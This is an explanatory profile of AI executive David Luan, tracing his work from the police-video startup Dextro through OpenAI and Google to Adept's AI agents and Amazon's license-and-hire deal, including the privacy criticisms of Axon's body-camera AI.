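# David Luan: career from Dextro and OpenAI to Adept and Amazon's AGI lab

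## Who is David Luan, and what did he do before OpenAI?

David Luan is an American AI engineer and executive. He co-founded the video-analysis startup Dextro, sold it in 2017, and then led engineering at OpenAI and worked on large language models at Google. He went on to co-found the AI agent company Adept, and he ran Amazon's AGI lab in San Francisco until February 2026.

Four terms come up throughout his career. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which lets it write, answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as clicking and typing, rather than only producing text. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary.

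Luan's work before OpenAI had little to do with language models. It began with robots and moved to video.

### Yale, iRobot and the Thiel Fellowship

Profiles of Luan usually say he studied applied mathematics and political science at Yale. In May 2011 the Yale Daily News listed him in the class of 2013, as one of four Yale students who had won a Thiel Fellowship, but did not mention what he studied. The fellowship, funded by the investor Peter Thiel, paid $100,000 over two years to people under 20, on condition that they stayed out of school and took no other job. Luan therefore had to leave Yale partway through, and the 2011 coverage does not show when he finished.

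Some online profiles give him an MIT degree instead, but nothing from the period supports this. The Thiel Foundation's press release for the first class of fellows, *Peter Thiel Announces Inaugural Class of 20 Under 20 Thiel Fellows*, describes Luan as a student at Andover and Yale and connects only other fellows with MIT. It also credits him with college courses at Worcester State in third grade and a computer science certificate by age 12, details that presumably came from Luan himself.

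Digital Trends wrote in 2011 that Luan had been a research intern at iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The only evidence for this is one line in a light feature, and the same paragraph misreports the foundation's release, placing his childhood courses at Andover and Yale instead of Worcester State. Still, the feature dates from the time and an internship is a modest claim, so it is plausible.

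### From laboratory robots to video

Luan won the fellowship with a plan for home robots that would do chores and some mental tasks, but the company he started had a different purpose. According to Yale Scientific's *The Road Less Traveled* (2012), he and Darren Zhu, another of the Yale fellows, founded Dextro to automate large laboratory experiments from end to end. They had abandoned it by April 2012. The equipment cost so much that only big biotech companies could buy it, and many of those were planning to cut their research budgets.

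The Dextro name carried over to the company Luan eventually sold. AlleyWatch, which covers New York startups, dates that company to 2013 and names Sanchit Arora as his co-founder. Other accounts begin in 2014, but the different launch dates of its products explain most of the disagreement. The Next Web (2015) reported that the pair launched a photo-analysis company in 2013 and extended it to video in 2014.

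Both founders had studied computer vision for robots. Luan told Xconomy, in *Dextro Rolls Out Way to Make Periscope Video Streams Discoverable*, that while living in San Francisco he had noticed more and more cameras going into robots and connected devices. He and Arora wrote a simple interface that let such devices use what their cameras recorded. Luan told AlleyWatch in 2015 that the early prototypes reached the top of the programmers' forum Hacker News and brought many enquiries from markets outside robotics, which the founders then pursued.

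They raised a $1.71 million seed round from the YEI Innovation Fund (Yale's startup fund), Connecticut Innovations, Two Sigma Ventures, RRE Ventures and KBS Ventures. Six individuals also invested: Tarek Sherif, Glen de Vries, Michael Provenzano, Esther Dyson, Semil Shah and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn co-founded Skype and has since become a prominent funder of research on risks from AI.

Dextro started with media companies. In May 2015 it launched a website that sorted live streams on Periscope, Twitter's broadcasting app, by what they showed. Over one week the site counted 46,000 streams of people talking to the camera and 14,000 of crowds. That September Dextro released a fuller product, Sight, Sound and Motion, and charged by usage. Luan told Xconomy that the news site Mic.com used it to search through footage from citizen journalists (*Dextro Refines Its Video Discovery Strategy with Sight,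 Sound & Motion*).

### How the product worked

Dextro's software searched videos by their contents, while most video search at the time relied on text attached to a clip, such as a title, caption or hashtag.

Dextro's first step was to train a neural network using deep learning. In this method, engineers give the network many labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a gun or a stop sign looks like, and the training procedure adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels.

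The trained network then processed new footage. One frame may be enough to identify an object or a setting, but an action is harder because a still image of a running person does not distinguish a foot chase from a jog. To recognize an action, the software had to track a figure across hundreds of frames, many of them blurred. Earlier versions had used only the visuals. Sight, Sound and Motion combined the images, audio track and movement in a single model, so users could find the right clip through a touchdown catch or a celebrity's spoken name.

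Gizmodo described how Dextro's software created a timeline of when each object or movement appeared and how often. Users could then search a whole archive for something like "traffic stop". Dextro also wanted to pull out useful stills for police automatically, such as the best view of a possible weapon in a three-minute video.

Police footage made this work harder. In *Dextro*, an account of working at the company as an engineer in 2016 and 2017, Singla recalls that models trained on clean video failed on body-camera recordings, which had bad light and constant motion. Singla built a tool that found "hard negatives", the deceptive examples that the models got wrong, and fed them back into training. Singla says this cut the time needed to validate a model from two weeks to two days. Outsiders doubted that anyone had solved the problem. Carl Vondrick, a computer vision researcher at MIT, told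 Undark for *In Police Body Camera Footage, Tech Companies See a Niche* (2017) that machines could recognise a handshake but could not yet combine information over the minutes that a longer event takes.

### The argument from unwatched footage

In autumn 2015, Luan still described public safety as a future market. In December, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited Dextro to meet police departments and camera makers, and the company shifted its focus to police video.

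Luan argued that software could find the few relevant seconds in large volumes of police video: "We're doing the hard legwork, and the judgment call is still made by people." Undark gave the example of Cincinnati, where the police department had given cameras to 650 officers in August 2016 and within months held 14,690 hours of video. The department was assigning nine people to process it.

Alasdair Field, who ran the camera company Reveal Media, did not think police needed this. He told Undark that 99 times out of 100 a user could find the right video from its time, place and case number. That is a good point about incidents somebody has already reported, but it does not help with footage that nobody knows to look for, and Luan's premise has held up well there. Seven years later, Michigan Public's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) reported that the vast majority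 of police body-camera video still went unwatched, and that departments were now using AI to review it.

### The sale to TASER

TASER International, which renamed itself Axon Enterprise in April 2017, made stun guns and dominated the American market for police body cameras. It could offer data to Dextro. In the company's press release of 9 February, *TASER Makes Two Acquisitions to Create "Axon AI"* (2017), Luan said that Dextro's methods needed large amounts of training video and that TASER's customers held the largest collection of law-enforcement footage in existence. According to the release, the collection exceeded 5.2 petabytes, or 5.2 million gigabytes.

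The release did not give the price, and news reports such as Miller's *Taser Creates AI Unit Filled With Startup Acquisitions* could only repeat that it was undisclosed. Axon disclosed it a year later in its *Form 10-K* for 2017, the annual report that American public companies file with the securities regulator. Axon completed the purchase on 8 February 2017 for $7.5 million. This included $1.0 million that Dextro's former stockholders would get only if the business met certain targets, and they had earned none of it by the end of 2017. Axon separately promised former Dextro employees about $1.4 million in earn-outs, which it treated as pay and left out of the price.

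Accounting rules require a buyer to divide the price among the things it has bought. Axon did so as follows.

| Item | Value (US$ thousands) |
|---|---|
| Developed technology | 5,800 |
| Goodwill | 2,703 |
| Property and equipment | 46 |
| Accounts receivable | 12 |
| Deferred tax liabilities, net | −1,074 |
| **Total purchase price** | **7,487** |

Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify, and in a company like Dextro it largely reflects the team. Customers owed Dextro only $12,000 on the day of the sale, which suggests that the business was small and that TASER wanted it for its software and its people. The price was a little over four times the seed round, a decent but modest result for the investors.

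The annual report shows that Axon bought Dextro, but a few profiles say Luan sold it to ExxonMobil. Summify's *Dextro*, a machine-made summary of a video, names the buyer as "Exxon", most likely because software misheard "Axon".

### Luan at Axon

TASER combined Dextro with a computer vision team from the watchmaker Fossil Group to form Axon AI, a group of nearly 20 researchers and engineers. Dextro's software was to be its technical base. GeekWire reported that the group would be centred in Seattle, while Luan told AlleyWatch that he and his colleagues were setting up a research group in New York.

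His role is also somewhat unclear. By October 2017 he was Director of AI, according to Police Magazine's *LAPD Selects Axon AI Research Team as Official Artificial Intelligence Partner* (2017). But earlier that year Axon had hired Mojtaba Solgi from Uber to lead its AI research division, as the privacy association IAPP noted, so Luan shouldn't be described simply as the head of AI research. The main achievement on record from his months there is the Los Angeles contract. The city's police had gathered more than 33 years' worth of video in a single year. They compared several vendors' systems as part of a 14-month trial and judged Axon's models the most accurate.

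Some profiles also list a job at Tesla, but the announcements and news reports from these years don't mention one. "Tesla" may be a mistake for "Taser".

### The surveillance objection

Civil-liberties advocates criticized the purchase almost immediately. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told Gizmodo that body cameras record many people whose activities are of no public interest, and that privacy was a reason not to index such footage the way Dextro's software would. Alvaro Bedoya, who directed Georgetown's centre on privacy and technology, said, "Taxpayers wanted an accountability tool, not a surveillance tool."

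The Intercept's *Taser Will Use Police Body Camera Videos "to Anticipate Criminal Activity"* (2017) raised two further criticisms, one legal and one about bias. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, pointed out that the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, applies when police collect information. Few rules govern what they do with it later, so they could search a video archive repeatedly. The criticism about bias was that body cameras point away from the officers wearing them, and officers would probably supply many of the labels. If they tended to label certain civilians as aggressive, a network trained on those labels would do the same.

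Luan told Gizmodo that Dextro had consulted academics at Stanford and UCLA about profiling, that police departments would use the software after the fact, and that a person would always make the final judgment. He called the quality of that judgment "a separate issue". When the reporter asked whether officers might mine footage to justify a shooting, he replied that they could already do that because the footage existed.

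These replies deal with the fear of a machine that decides whom to suspect, but not with Stanley's objection to the index. Even if a human makes every final decision, that person can still use the index to search thousands of hours of footage of bystanders.

The company's assurances were harder to believe. A spokesperson told The Intercept that "Axon is not building predictive policing", yet TASER had published a report that same year promoting AI as a way to anticipate crime. Rick Smith, the chief executive, said current work was limited to uncontroversial tasks such as blurring faces and transcribing audio, but he would not rule out face recognition when Quartz asked about it for *America's largest body-camera supplier is giving police free AI*. Smith had one strong answer to Bedoya. Axon was training software on footage that reviewers had already examined for misconduct, hoping to detect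 unnoticed abuse from signs such as raised voices or racial slurs. This would have helped hold police accountable, at least in departments willing to use it.

Axon also promised an ethics board, and Quartz reported in April 2017 that Luan would lead it. The board first met in April 2018, some months after he had left for OpenAI. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 40 civil rights, technology and media groups greeted the board with a letter of concern. Board member Jeremy Gillula later told MuckRock (*Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*) that as far as he knew, the board could not force Axon to do anything.

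Dextro's speciality, video search, took longer to reach police than Smith had predicted. He promised customers "pretty robust" video search during 2018 in Police Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement* (October 2017), but in early 2019 an Axon spokesperson said the company was still developing search by objects and actions. Axon has since gone further with Smith's other idea, the automatic police report. Its Draft One tool uses a variant of ChatGPT to draft reports from body-camera audio. In July 2025 the digital-rights group EFF concluded that Axon's design leaves no meaningful way to audit the tool's use.

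## What did he do at OpenAI and Google?

Luan left Axon for OpenAI in late 2017, five years before it released ChatGPT. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco with about 35 staff. He helped run the lab for nearly three years, then worked on large language models at Google for about a year.

### Dates and titles

The dates of Luan's time at OpenAI are fairly certain. Police Magazine still placed him at Axon in October 2017, and his speaker biography, Masters of Scale's *David Luan*, places him at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. LittleSis' *David Luan*, an entry in a database of influential people, also gives 2020 as the year he left.

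Luan himself seems to be the only source for the months in which he started and left each job. Lessie's *VP, Autonomy Team / Head of AGI SF Lab / Amazon*, a machine-generated profile that seems to copy the job history he posts online, lists him first as director of engineering and then as vice president from July 2018 to September 2020. He then directed the large models effort at Google Research until November 2021. The speaker biography omits the directorship and lists him as a vice president from the start. Journalists quoted him as vice president in February 2019, so he certainly had that title by then.

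### Running OpenAI's teams

According to the biography, Luan oversaw OpenAI's fundamental research, language, supercomputing, reinforcement learning, safety, and policy teams, which would have been most of the lab.

In March 2024, Luan described the job on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, in the episode *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. He said that on his second or third day, the co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever asked him to manage the people who reported to them, so that they could return to hands-on technical work. The biggest project at the time used reinforcement learning to play the video game Dota 2. Luan had to group the other early efforts into teams and give the basic research a direction. He also needed a better account of what OpenAI was for, because without one, he said, it was just a smaller version of Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, for people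 who didn't want to commute to Mountain View.

Luan chose a few large scientific goals and pursued them whether or not the methods were new. He compared his role to managing a portfolio. He persuaded researchers to work on a small number of good ideas, moved resources to the ones that worked and closed down others. OpenAI also put researchers and engineers on the same teams, which Luan considers one of its early strengths, according to TubeGraph, a machine-generated summary of a later interview.

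The supercomputing team, for example, worked closely with the chipmaker Nvidia. Christopher Berner ran the team, and its members included Scott Gray, a specialist in making graphics chips run faster. When the team learned that Nvidia's next chip, the A100, would be able to skip some calculations, it considered using this ability to train models.

Luan also helped raise money. He flew to Seattle with Sam Altman, who led OpenAI, and its finance chief for the last meeting before Microsoft first invested in the company, putting in $1 billion in 2019. He presented the research plan and demonstrated GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The team had finished that version only a day or two earlier, and Luan said he was up all night because he knew his hosts would want to type in whatever they liked.

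He ran the research with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amodei was also a vice president, according to OpenAI's (2020) announcement of his departure that December.

### Safety and policy

Luan has said very little in public about the safety and policy teams. His main contribution on record concerns GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would release only a much smaller version of the model because it feared malicious use. Luan helped explain the decision to the press, warning in Wired that people who meant harm could have the model write "high-quality fake news", as reported in The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?* OpenAI released the full model that November.

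He touched on the subject again when he told Latent Space that he had worked hard before the Microsoft meeting to keep the model from "saying anything bad", but there he was worried about a demonstration going wrong. He did not explain in either remark what he asked of the safety and policy teams or which of their decisions he made.

Other people led this work on GPT-3, the next model. The contributions statement in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) credits Jack Clark with leading the analysis of ethical impacts and Ariel Herbert-Voss with the analysis of malicious use. Luan may well have managed the teams, but there is no sign that he shaped their research.

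### GPT-2, GPT-3, CLIP and DALL-E

The biography also credits Luan with "shipping models like GPT, CLIP, and DALL-E". The papers support only part of this claim. The table includes two papers from his time at Google.

| Work | Made public | Luan's place in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Fourth of six authors |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Thanked, not an author |
| Image GPT | June 2020 | Sixth of seven authors |
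| CLIP | January 2021 | Not an author |
| DALL-E | January 2021 | Not an author |
| Scratchpads (Google) | December 2021 | Tenth of twelve authors |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 40th of 67 authors |

GPT-2 is his strongest credit. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learned by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Luan told Latent Space that he spent "a good bit of time just sprinting" to help Alec Radford, the lead author, finish the paper. The paper's section on the model's design was only about a paragraph long because GPT-2 was an ordinary Transformer, a kind of network Google researchers introduced in 2017. Both men expected senior researchers to complain that it contained nothing new. GPT-2 is missing from dblp's list of his computer science publications, probably because OpenAI published the paper only on its own website.

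He has a weaker claim to credit for the first GPT, which came out in June 2018. He was not one of its four authors, and in 2024 he could not remember whether he had joined OpenAI by then. He would have been there already if he joined in late 2017.

Luan was a manager on GPT-3. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" acknowledges his "initial support in scaling up this project" and names Amodei as the person who designed and led the research. It also credits Berner with work on the computing clusters and Gray with fast code for the chips, and both were on a team that Luan oversaw. People under him therefore did important work on GPT-3, but Latent Space's hosts give him too much credit when they say that "David's team" made all three GPT models.

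OpenAI released CLIP and DALL-E about four months after Luan left. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million such pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). DALL-E produces pictures from written descriptions. Projects of this size take months, so work on both may have started while he was still there, but the papers don't give start dates.

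Luan has at least a technical link to DALL-E. He co-wrote the paper on Image GPT, which applied the GPT approach to pictures by generating an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021) explains that DALL-E turned each picture into a grid of 1,024 image tokens, put up to 256 text tokens in front, and trained a Transformer on the two as a single sequence. *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (2021), a later paper on image generation, describes DALL-E as Image GPT guided by a text prompt.

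Radford and colleagues designed CLIP to learn by matching rather than by generating images, citing Image GPT as evidence that generating takes over ten times as much computing power.

It's also unclear how much Luan did on Image GPT. He told Latent Space that GPT-2 was the last paper he "got to really touch" before the work of building the research organization took over, and Image GPT came out more than a year later.

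### Large models at Google

Luan joined Google in September 2020, if the dates in his profile are right, and told Latent Space that he led Google's language model effort for a year. An interviewer for Greylock, one of his later investors, introduced him in *The State of AI Language Models* as having led "a lot of large models efforts" there.

The biography also says he "co-led Google Brain", which sounds as if he was one of two people running the group. Luan used the same phrase on the podcast but immediately explained it as "one of the brain leads", and his profile gives his title as director. It is safer to describe him as one of several leaders within Google Brain. Some profiles say he co-founded Brain, which is wrong because Google started it in 2011, the year Luan won his Thiel Fellowship.

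PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, is the largest model whose paper lists Luan as an author. The paper has 67 authors and was published months after he left Google, so it is good evidence that he took part but doesn't show how much he did.

Luan also says his interest in agents took shape in these years. In a podcast from the investment firm Redpoint, *David Luan* (2025), he recalled thinking in 2020 that next-word prediction would not be enough for AGI. This training penalizes a model for producing anything outside its data, including new knowledge, so he expected researchers would have to combine it with reinforcement learning. He was speaking after the combination had succeeded, so hindsight may have affected his recollection. At Google he started working on what the field now calls tool use, in which a language model decides when to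 call on other software.

### The scratchpad method

The other Google paper, *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021), describes a simple idea that became important, which was to train language models to write out the intermediate steps before answering, in a space called a scratchpad. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, so if it has to answer immediately, it does no more work on a hard sum than on an easy one.

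For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 and carries nothing, and finally the answer, 86. The extra text lets the model do more calculation on longer problems and refer back to the steps instead of holding them all internally.

The team trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one improved steadily as they got larger. The scratchpad raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7% after training, and accuracy at predicting the output of short artificial computer programs from 20% to 41.5%.

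The scratchpad did not always help. When the team trained a model on only 374 programming tasks written by people, it got 5% right with the scratchpad and 10% without. The model did better with the scratchpad once the team added more training examples.

Luan was the tenth of twelve authors, and the lead author, Maxwell Nye, was an MIT student visiting Google, so this was not Luan's invention. But written steps of this kind later became central to how AI models reason. They also let people check a model's work, as Nye and colleagues did when they used the scratchpads to find common errors. Checking written reasoning has since become a subject in AI safety. The entry *David Luan* in the author index CSAuthors includes only one safety paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), which is about watching models' written reasoning for signs of trouble.

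### Why Google did not build GPT-3

Google had invented the Transformer and had far more computing power than OpenAI. Luan told Latent Space that while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, he woke up stressed every day. He assumed that Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher who had talked publicly about models with a trillion parameters, would get there first.

Luan says this didn't happen because Google could not concentrate its resources. Brain had an internal market, the Brain Credit Marketplace, where researchers spent credits on chips at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job "had to convince like 19 or 20 of your colleagues not to do work". He thinks Google would have destroyed OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half its chips.

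Such a market can leave a large project without enough chips. Suppose 20 researchers have equal credits and share 2,000 chips, so each can get 100. One of them wants to train a model that needs all 2,000 for a month. With only 100 chips, training would take 20 months, and the design would probably be out of date by the end. To finish in a month, the researcher needs all 19 colleagues to give up their chips. Even if each is 90% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is only about 14%.

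They may also have good reasons to refuse. Say 20 researchers each have a small project worth 1 to them, and the large model is worth 30 in total. If its leader gets half the benefit, the other 19 share 15, or about 0.8 each. Each of them is better off refusing, so the lab ends up with small projects worth 20 in total instead of a large model worth 30. A manager who controls the chips can avoid this by assigning them to the large model.

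The imbalance in computing was even greater with GPT-3. Brown and colleagues measure training in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a quadrillion calculations a second. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, while a version with 1.3 billion parameters, close to the size of GPT-2, took 27.5. The computation used to train GPT-3 could therefore have trained about 130 of the smaller models, each of which could have been a separate research project.

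Still, the market may not be the full explanation. By his own dates, Luan joined Google months after GPT-3 came out, so although he saw the market in operation, he was inferring that it had held Google back earlier. He also had a stake in the argument, because in 2024 he was running a startup and told the podcast that a new generation of companies would beat the existing labs in the same way.

In 2019, Google researchers trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues estimate that this took 382 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a tenth of what GPT-3 took but more than the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 did. So Google could already put together a large training run, though not one on the scale of GPT-3. By 2022 it had trained PaLM, so the obstacle was temporary.

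OpenAI also had evidence to support the bet. According to Brown and colleagues, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, and the team used their measurements of how performance grows with size to guide decisions. Evidence that a big project will work makes it much easier to take chips away from other projects.

Shazeer, who left Google in 2021, has complained instead about the company's reluctance to launch a chatbot. That reluctance helps explain why Google had no product like ChatGPT, but a company can train a model without releasing it. Luan's account better explains why Google didn't train its own GPT-3 first, and he is probably right that scattered resources were a large part of the reason.

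## What did Adept build, and why did its founders go to Amazon?

Adept was a San Francisco startup that tried to build an AI agent able to operate ordinary office software. Luan ran it from the start until June 2024, when he, four other co-founders and most of the staff moved to Amazon.

### Founders and funding

LittleSis dates Adept's founding to 2021, while Latent Space and most news reports give 2022. Luan's own job history lists him at Google until November 2021, and Adept announced itself on 26 April 2022. The founders may have started planning in the last weeks of 2021, but 2022 is the better founding date.

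Luan was Adept's chief executive. Ashish Vaswani, the chief scientist, and Niki Parmar, the chief technology officer, had worked with him at Google and were two of the Transformer's inventors. Parmar told Kahn (2022), for *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta*, that they left Google because the company set up its AI research to improve existing products, and she wanted to create a new kind of product. She and Vaswani soon left Adept and started Essential AI.

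Four more co-founders stayed until the Amazon deal: Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot. Nye and Odena had worked with Luan on the scratchpad paper.

Adept raised about $415 million in two rounds. Greylock and Addition led the first, a $65 million Series A that Adept announced at its launch. Its individual investors included Andrej Karpathy, who then ran Tesla's Autopilot team. On 14 March 2023 Adept announced a $350 million Series B, led by General Catalyst and co-led by Spark Capital. Microsoft also invested at some point. Forbes reported a valuation of at least $1 billion, citing anonymous sources, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. Later coverage often repeats the figure as fact.

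### How ACT-1 carried out a request

GPT-3 could write an email but couldn't open a mail program and send it. Adept set out to build a model that could. Luan said at the launch that the company was training it "to use every software tool and API that people use today" (an API is an interface through which one program sends commands to another).

In an early demonstration, which Kahn described in July 2022, Adept's software worked with a database. A user asked for the name and population of every country, then for a bar chart, and then for only the six largest countries. When the user complained that the horizontal axis was still hard to read, the software tilted the labels. Vaswani said the software would learn from this kind of human feedback as well as from existing text.

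Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) introduced the company's first large model that September. ACT-1, short for Action Transformer, worked in the Chrome browser. In one video, which Spiria's *ACT-1, your new AI assistant* (2022) describes, a user asked for a house in Houston that would suit a family of four on a budget of $600,000. ACT-1 handled such a request in a loop:

1. The user typed the request into a text box.
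2. A browser extension converted the visible part of the page into a simplified description, in a format that Adept had designed to work across websites. The buttons, menus and text fields on the page were the things the model could act on.
3. The model picked one of them and an action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. On the property site Redfin, it typed a search.
4. The extension carried out the action. The page changed, and the model received a new description.
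5. The model chose its next action from the new page. It went on adjusting the search settings until a suitable house appeared.

Some of this required knowledge of the world. A property site has a field for price but probably none for "family of four", so the model had to turn the phrase into something like a number of bedrooms.

The loop also let the model detect mistakes. If a click opened the wrong menu, the next description would show that menu, and the model could close it. Adept did not describe a separate step in which the model checked the finished job against the request. It relied on the user to do that, and reported that ACT-1 could correct a mistake after one piece of feedback.

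Adept demonstrated ACT-1 in selected, sped-up videos and published no success rates, so how often the model succeeded is unknown. Adept promised a technical post with much more detail, but its list of announcements for the next sixteen months doesn't include one.

### How Fuyu-8B read a screen

Adept needed a model that could process images of a screen. Web pages are relatively easy for software to read because the text and buttons are in the page's code, but office workers also use charts, slides and PDFs, where much of the information is in the image. And as Towards AI explains, many business programs lack a complete API, so an agent has to use the same buttons and menus as a person.

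On 17 October 2023 Adept released Fuyu-8B, a small version of the model behind its product. Most models that handled both images and text at the time had a separate image encoder, a network trained on images to convert them into a form the language model could use. Engineers then trained the two parts together on low-resolution images, and sometimes again on sharper ones. Data Phoenix notes that these stages made the models complicated to train and enlarge.

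Fuyu-8B had no image encoder. According to Adept's *Fuyu-8B Model Card*, it cut the image into patches and fed them straight into the first layer of the language model. Suppose a patch is 30 pixels wide and 30 high. Each pixel has three colour values, so the patch amounts to a list of 2,700 numbers, *p*. A language model represents every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers of some fixed length. Fuyu multiplied the patch by a table of learned weights, *W*, to get a list of that same length:

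*v* = *Wp*

After that, the model processed *v* as it would a word. It took the patches row by row, with a special marker at the end of each row, like a line break in text. The markers let it handle images of any size or shape. With 30-pixel patches, a 1,920 by 1,080 screen would become 36 rows of 64 patches, or 2,304 in total, and a narrower window would have shorter rows.

Fuyu's method suited screens, which come in many shapes and contain a lot of small text. An encoder that accepts only one image size has to shrink or squash a wide screen, which can make button labels unreadable. The method's disadvantage is that large, sharp images become long sequences, which take more computing power to process.

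On a standard test of questions about photographs, Fuyu-8B scored 74.2, while the somewhat larger LLaVA 1.5 scored 80. On diagrams, it beat Qwen-VL, another larger model, by 64.5 to 62.3. The diagram result is consistent with a model designed for screens, though the model card includes no test of using software. Adept licensed the model for non-commercial use only and warned that researchers would need to train it further for their own purposes.

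NVIDIA once hosted Fuyu-8B for developers but has retired the service. NVIDIA's *fuyu-8b Model by Adept* advises developers to switch to another model.

### Luan's case for agents

In 2024, Luan told Latent Space that he defined useful AGI as a system that could do anything a person does on a computer. Adept had used nearly the same words when it introduced ACT-1. The definition was convenient for a company that sold software agents, because any improvement in the product counted as progress towards AGI. It was also more demanding than it sounds, because programmers and mathematicians do much of their work on computers. A model could learn to operate every program in an office and still be far from meeting the definition.

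Luan recalled debating a Berkeley professor who thought that building AGI would mean repeating all the computation that went into evolution. Luan thought researchers could take a shortcut by starting from the intelligence people already have. He considered reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had used for Dota, a very inefficient way for a model to relearn everything. A model trained on what people have written and done starts with much of that knowledge.

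In January 2024, Adept planned to use reinforcement learning to turn its basic models into agents. Its methods would include reward modelling, in which a second model scores the agent's attempts, and self-play, in which a system improves by practising against itself. This plan fits Luan's later account of his thinking in 2020, but it doesn't confirm that he held those views that early.

Agents also have to be far more reliable than chatbots, because errors accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, it will finish a 10-step task about 60% of the time and a 30-step task 21% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish the 30-step task 74% of the time. A company with limited money is therefore better off making a few workflows dependable than making thousands work occasionally.

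Adept began with the ambition to use every tool, but by 2024 it was automating particular workflows for business customers. In a June 2024 post quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Hires Founders From Enterprise AI Startup To Support 'AGI' Team*, the company reported automating workflows with "up to dozens of steps" for customers who depended on them, but again gave no failure rate.

Adept also addressed unreliability by keeping a person involved. In its launch announcement, the company promised a route to general intelligence "that puts people in the driver's seat", and Luan told Kahn to think of the software as "a universal teammate". Adept acknowledged that its models could cause harm if people misused them or if the models did not follow users' preferences. It planned to judge them by how well they satisfied users and to release them in stages.

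It makes sense to supervise software that can send emails and change customer records, but a worker who has to watch every click saves little time, which limits the software's value. Adept needed agents reliable enough that people could check only the important steps, and such agents were hard to build.

### Cost and competition

Adept was trying to build a business and its own large models at the same time. In July 2022, Parmar expected to have a basic product with customers within months. Nearly two years later, Adept still called its customers "beta customers", people who try a product before its general release.

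Adept's models were good for a company of its size. Adept (2024) described Fuyu-Heavy, a larger successor to Fuyu-8B, as the world's third most capable model for combined text and images, behind OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that both were 10 to 20 times bigger. On MMMU, a test of exam questions with pictures, Fuyu-Heavy beat Google's mid-sized Gemini Pro by only 0.4 points and trailed Gemini Ultra by 11.

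Building the model had taken four difficult months. Image data strained memory and storage, training was unstable, and good images were so scarce that Adept had to create some of its own. Adept then had to repeat much of this work for the next model, while its rivals had far more to spend. Inflection AI, another startup, had raised about $1.3 billion in a single round in 2023, and Amazon had put $4 billion into Anthropic.

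The Information reported in May 2024 that Adept was offering itself to buyers, including Meta, according to Maginative's *Amazon Hires Adept AI Founders, Licenses Their Tech*. Meta decided against a deal, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024), and Adept also held talks with Microsoft.

### The deal of 28 June 2024

Amazon hired Luan, Odena, Nye, Elsen and Szot to work on AGI under Rohit Prasad, who had previously run its Alexa voice assistant. Prasad's memo to staff, which GeekWire published in full, mentioned only "a few other" recruits, but *Amazon Onboards Adept*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that two thirds of Adept's staff moved. Amazon said about 20 people would remain at Adept, which would mean it had around 60 employees before the deal if two thirds left. GeekWire's figure of about 100 came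 from LinkedIn, where counts are often out of date.

Amazon also licensed Adept's agent technology, multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) and a few datasets. The licence was non-exclusive, so Adept could keep using the technology and license it to others.

Neither company published the price. The best account is Albergotti's *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (2024), which relied on people briefed on the terms. Adept would get around $25 million, and its investors, who had put in $414 million, would roughly recover their money from funds that Amazon paid. Some of Albergotti's sources said Luan oversaw the arrangement because the founders did not want their investors to lose money. If Amazon covered both amounts in full, it paid about $440 million, but Adept may have had unspent cash that reduced the bill.

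The investors got their $414 million back. This was better than losing everything but still a disappointment, because they had valued the company at $1 billion and venture funds depend on a few large gains to make up for many losses.

Adept said that continuing to build both general intelligence and a business product would have required "significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", so it would focus on the product, using the models it already had. The commentator M.G. Siegler read this as an admission that a company pursuing AGI eventually needs an actual business.

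The explanation is financially plausible and fits the failed talks with other companies, but it explains why Adept stopped training large models better than why the founders left. For two years they had argued that building a useful product was the practical path to AGI. The deal separated the product from the AGI research, and the founders went with the research.

### Why regulators took an interest

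The employees resigned from Adept and took jobs at Amazon, which paid to license Adept's technology. Adept's ownership stayed the same, unlike Dextro's when Axon bought it. License-and-hire deals like Amazon's are also known as "reverse acquihires".

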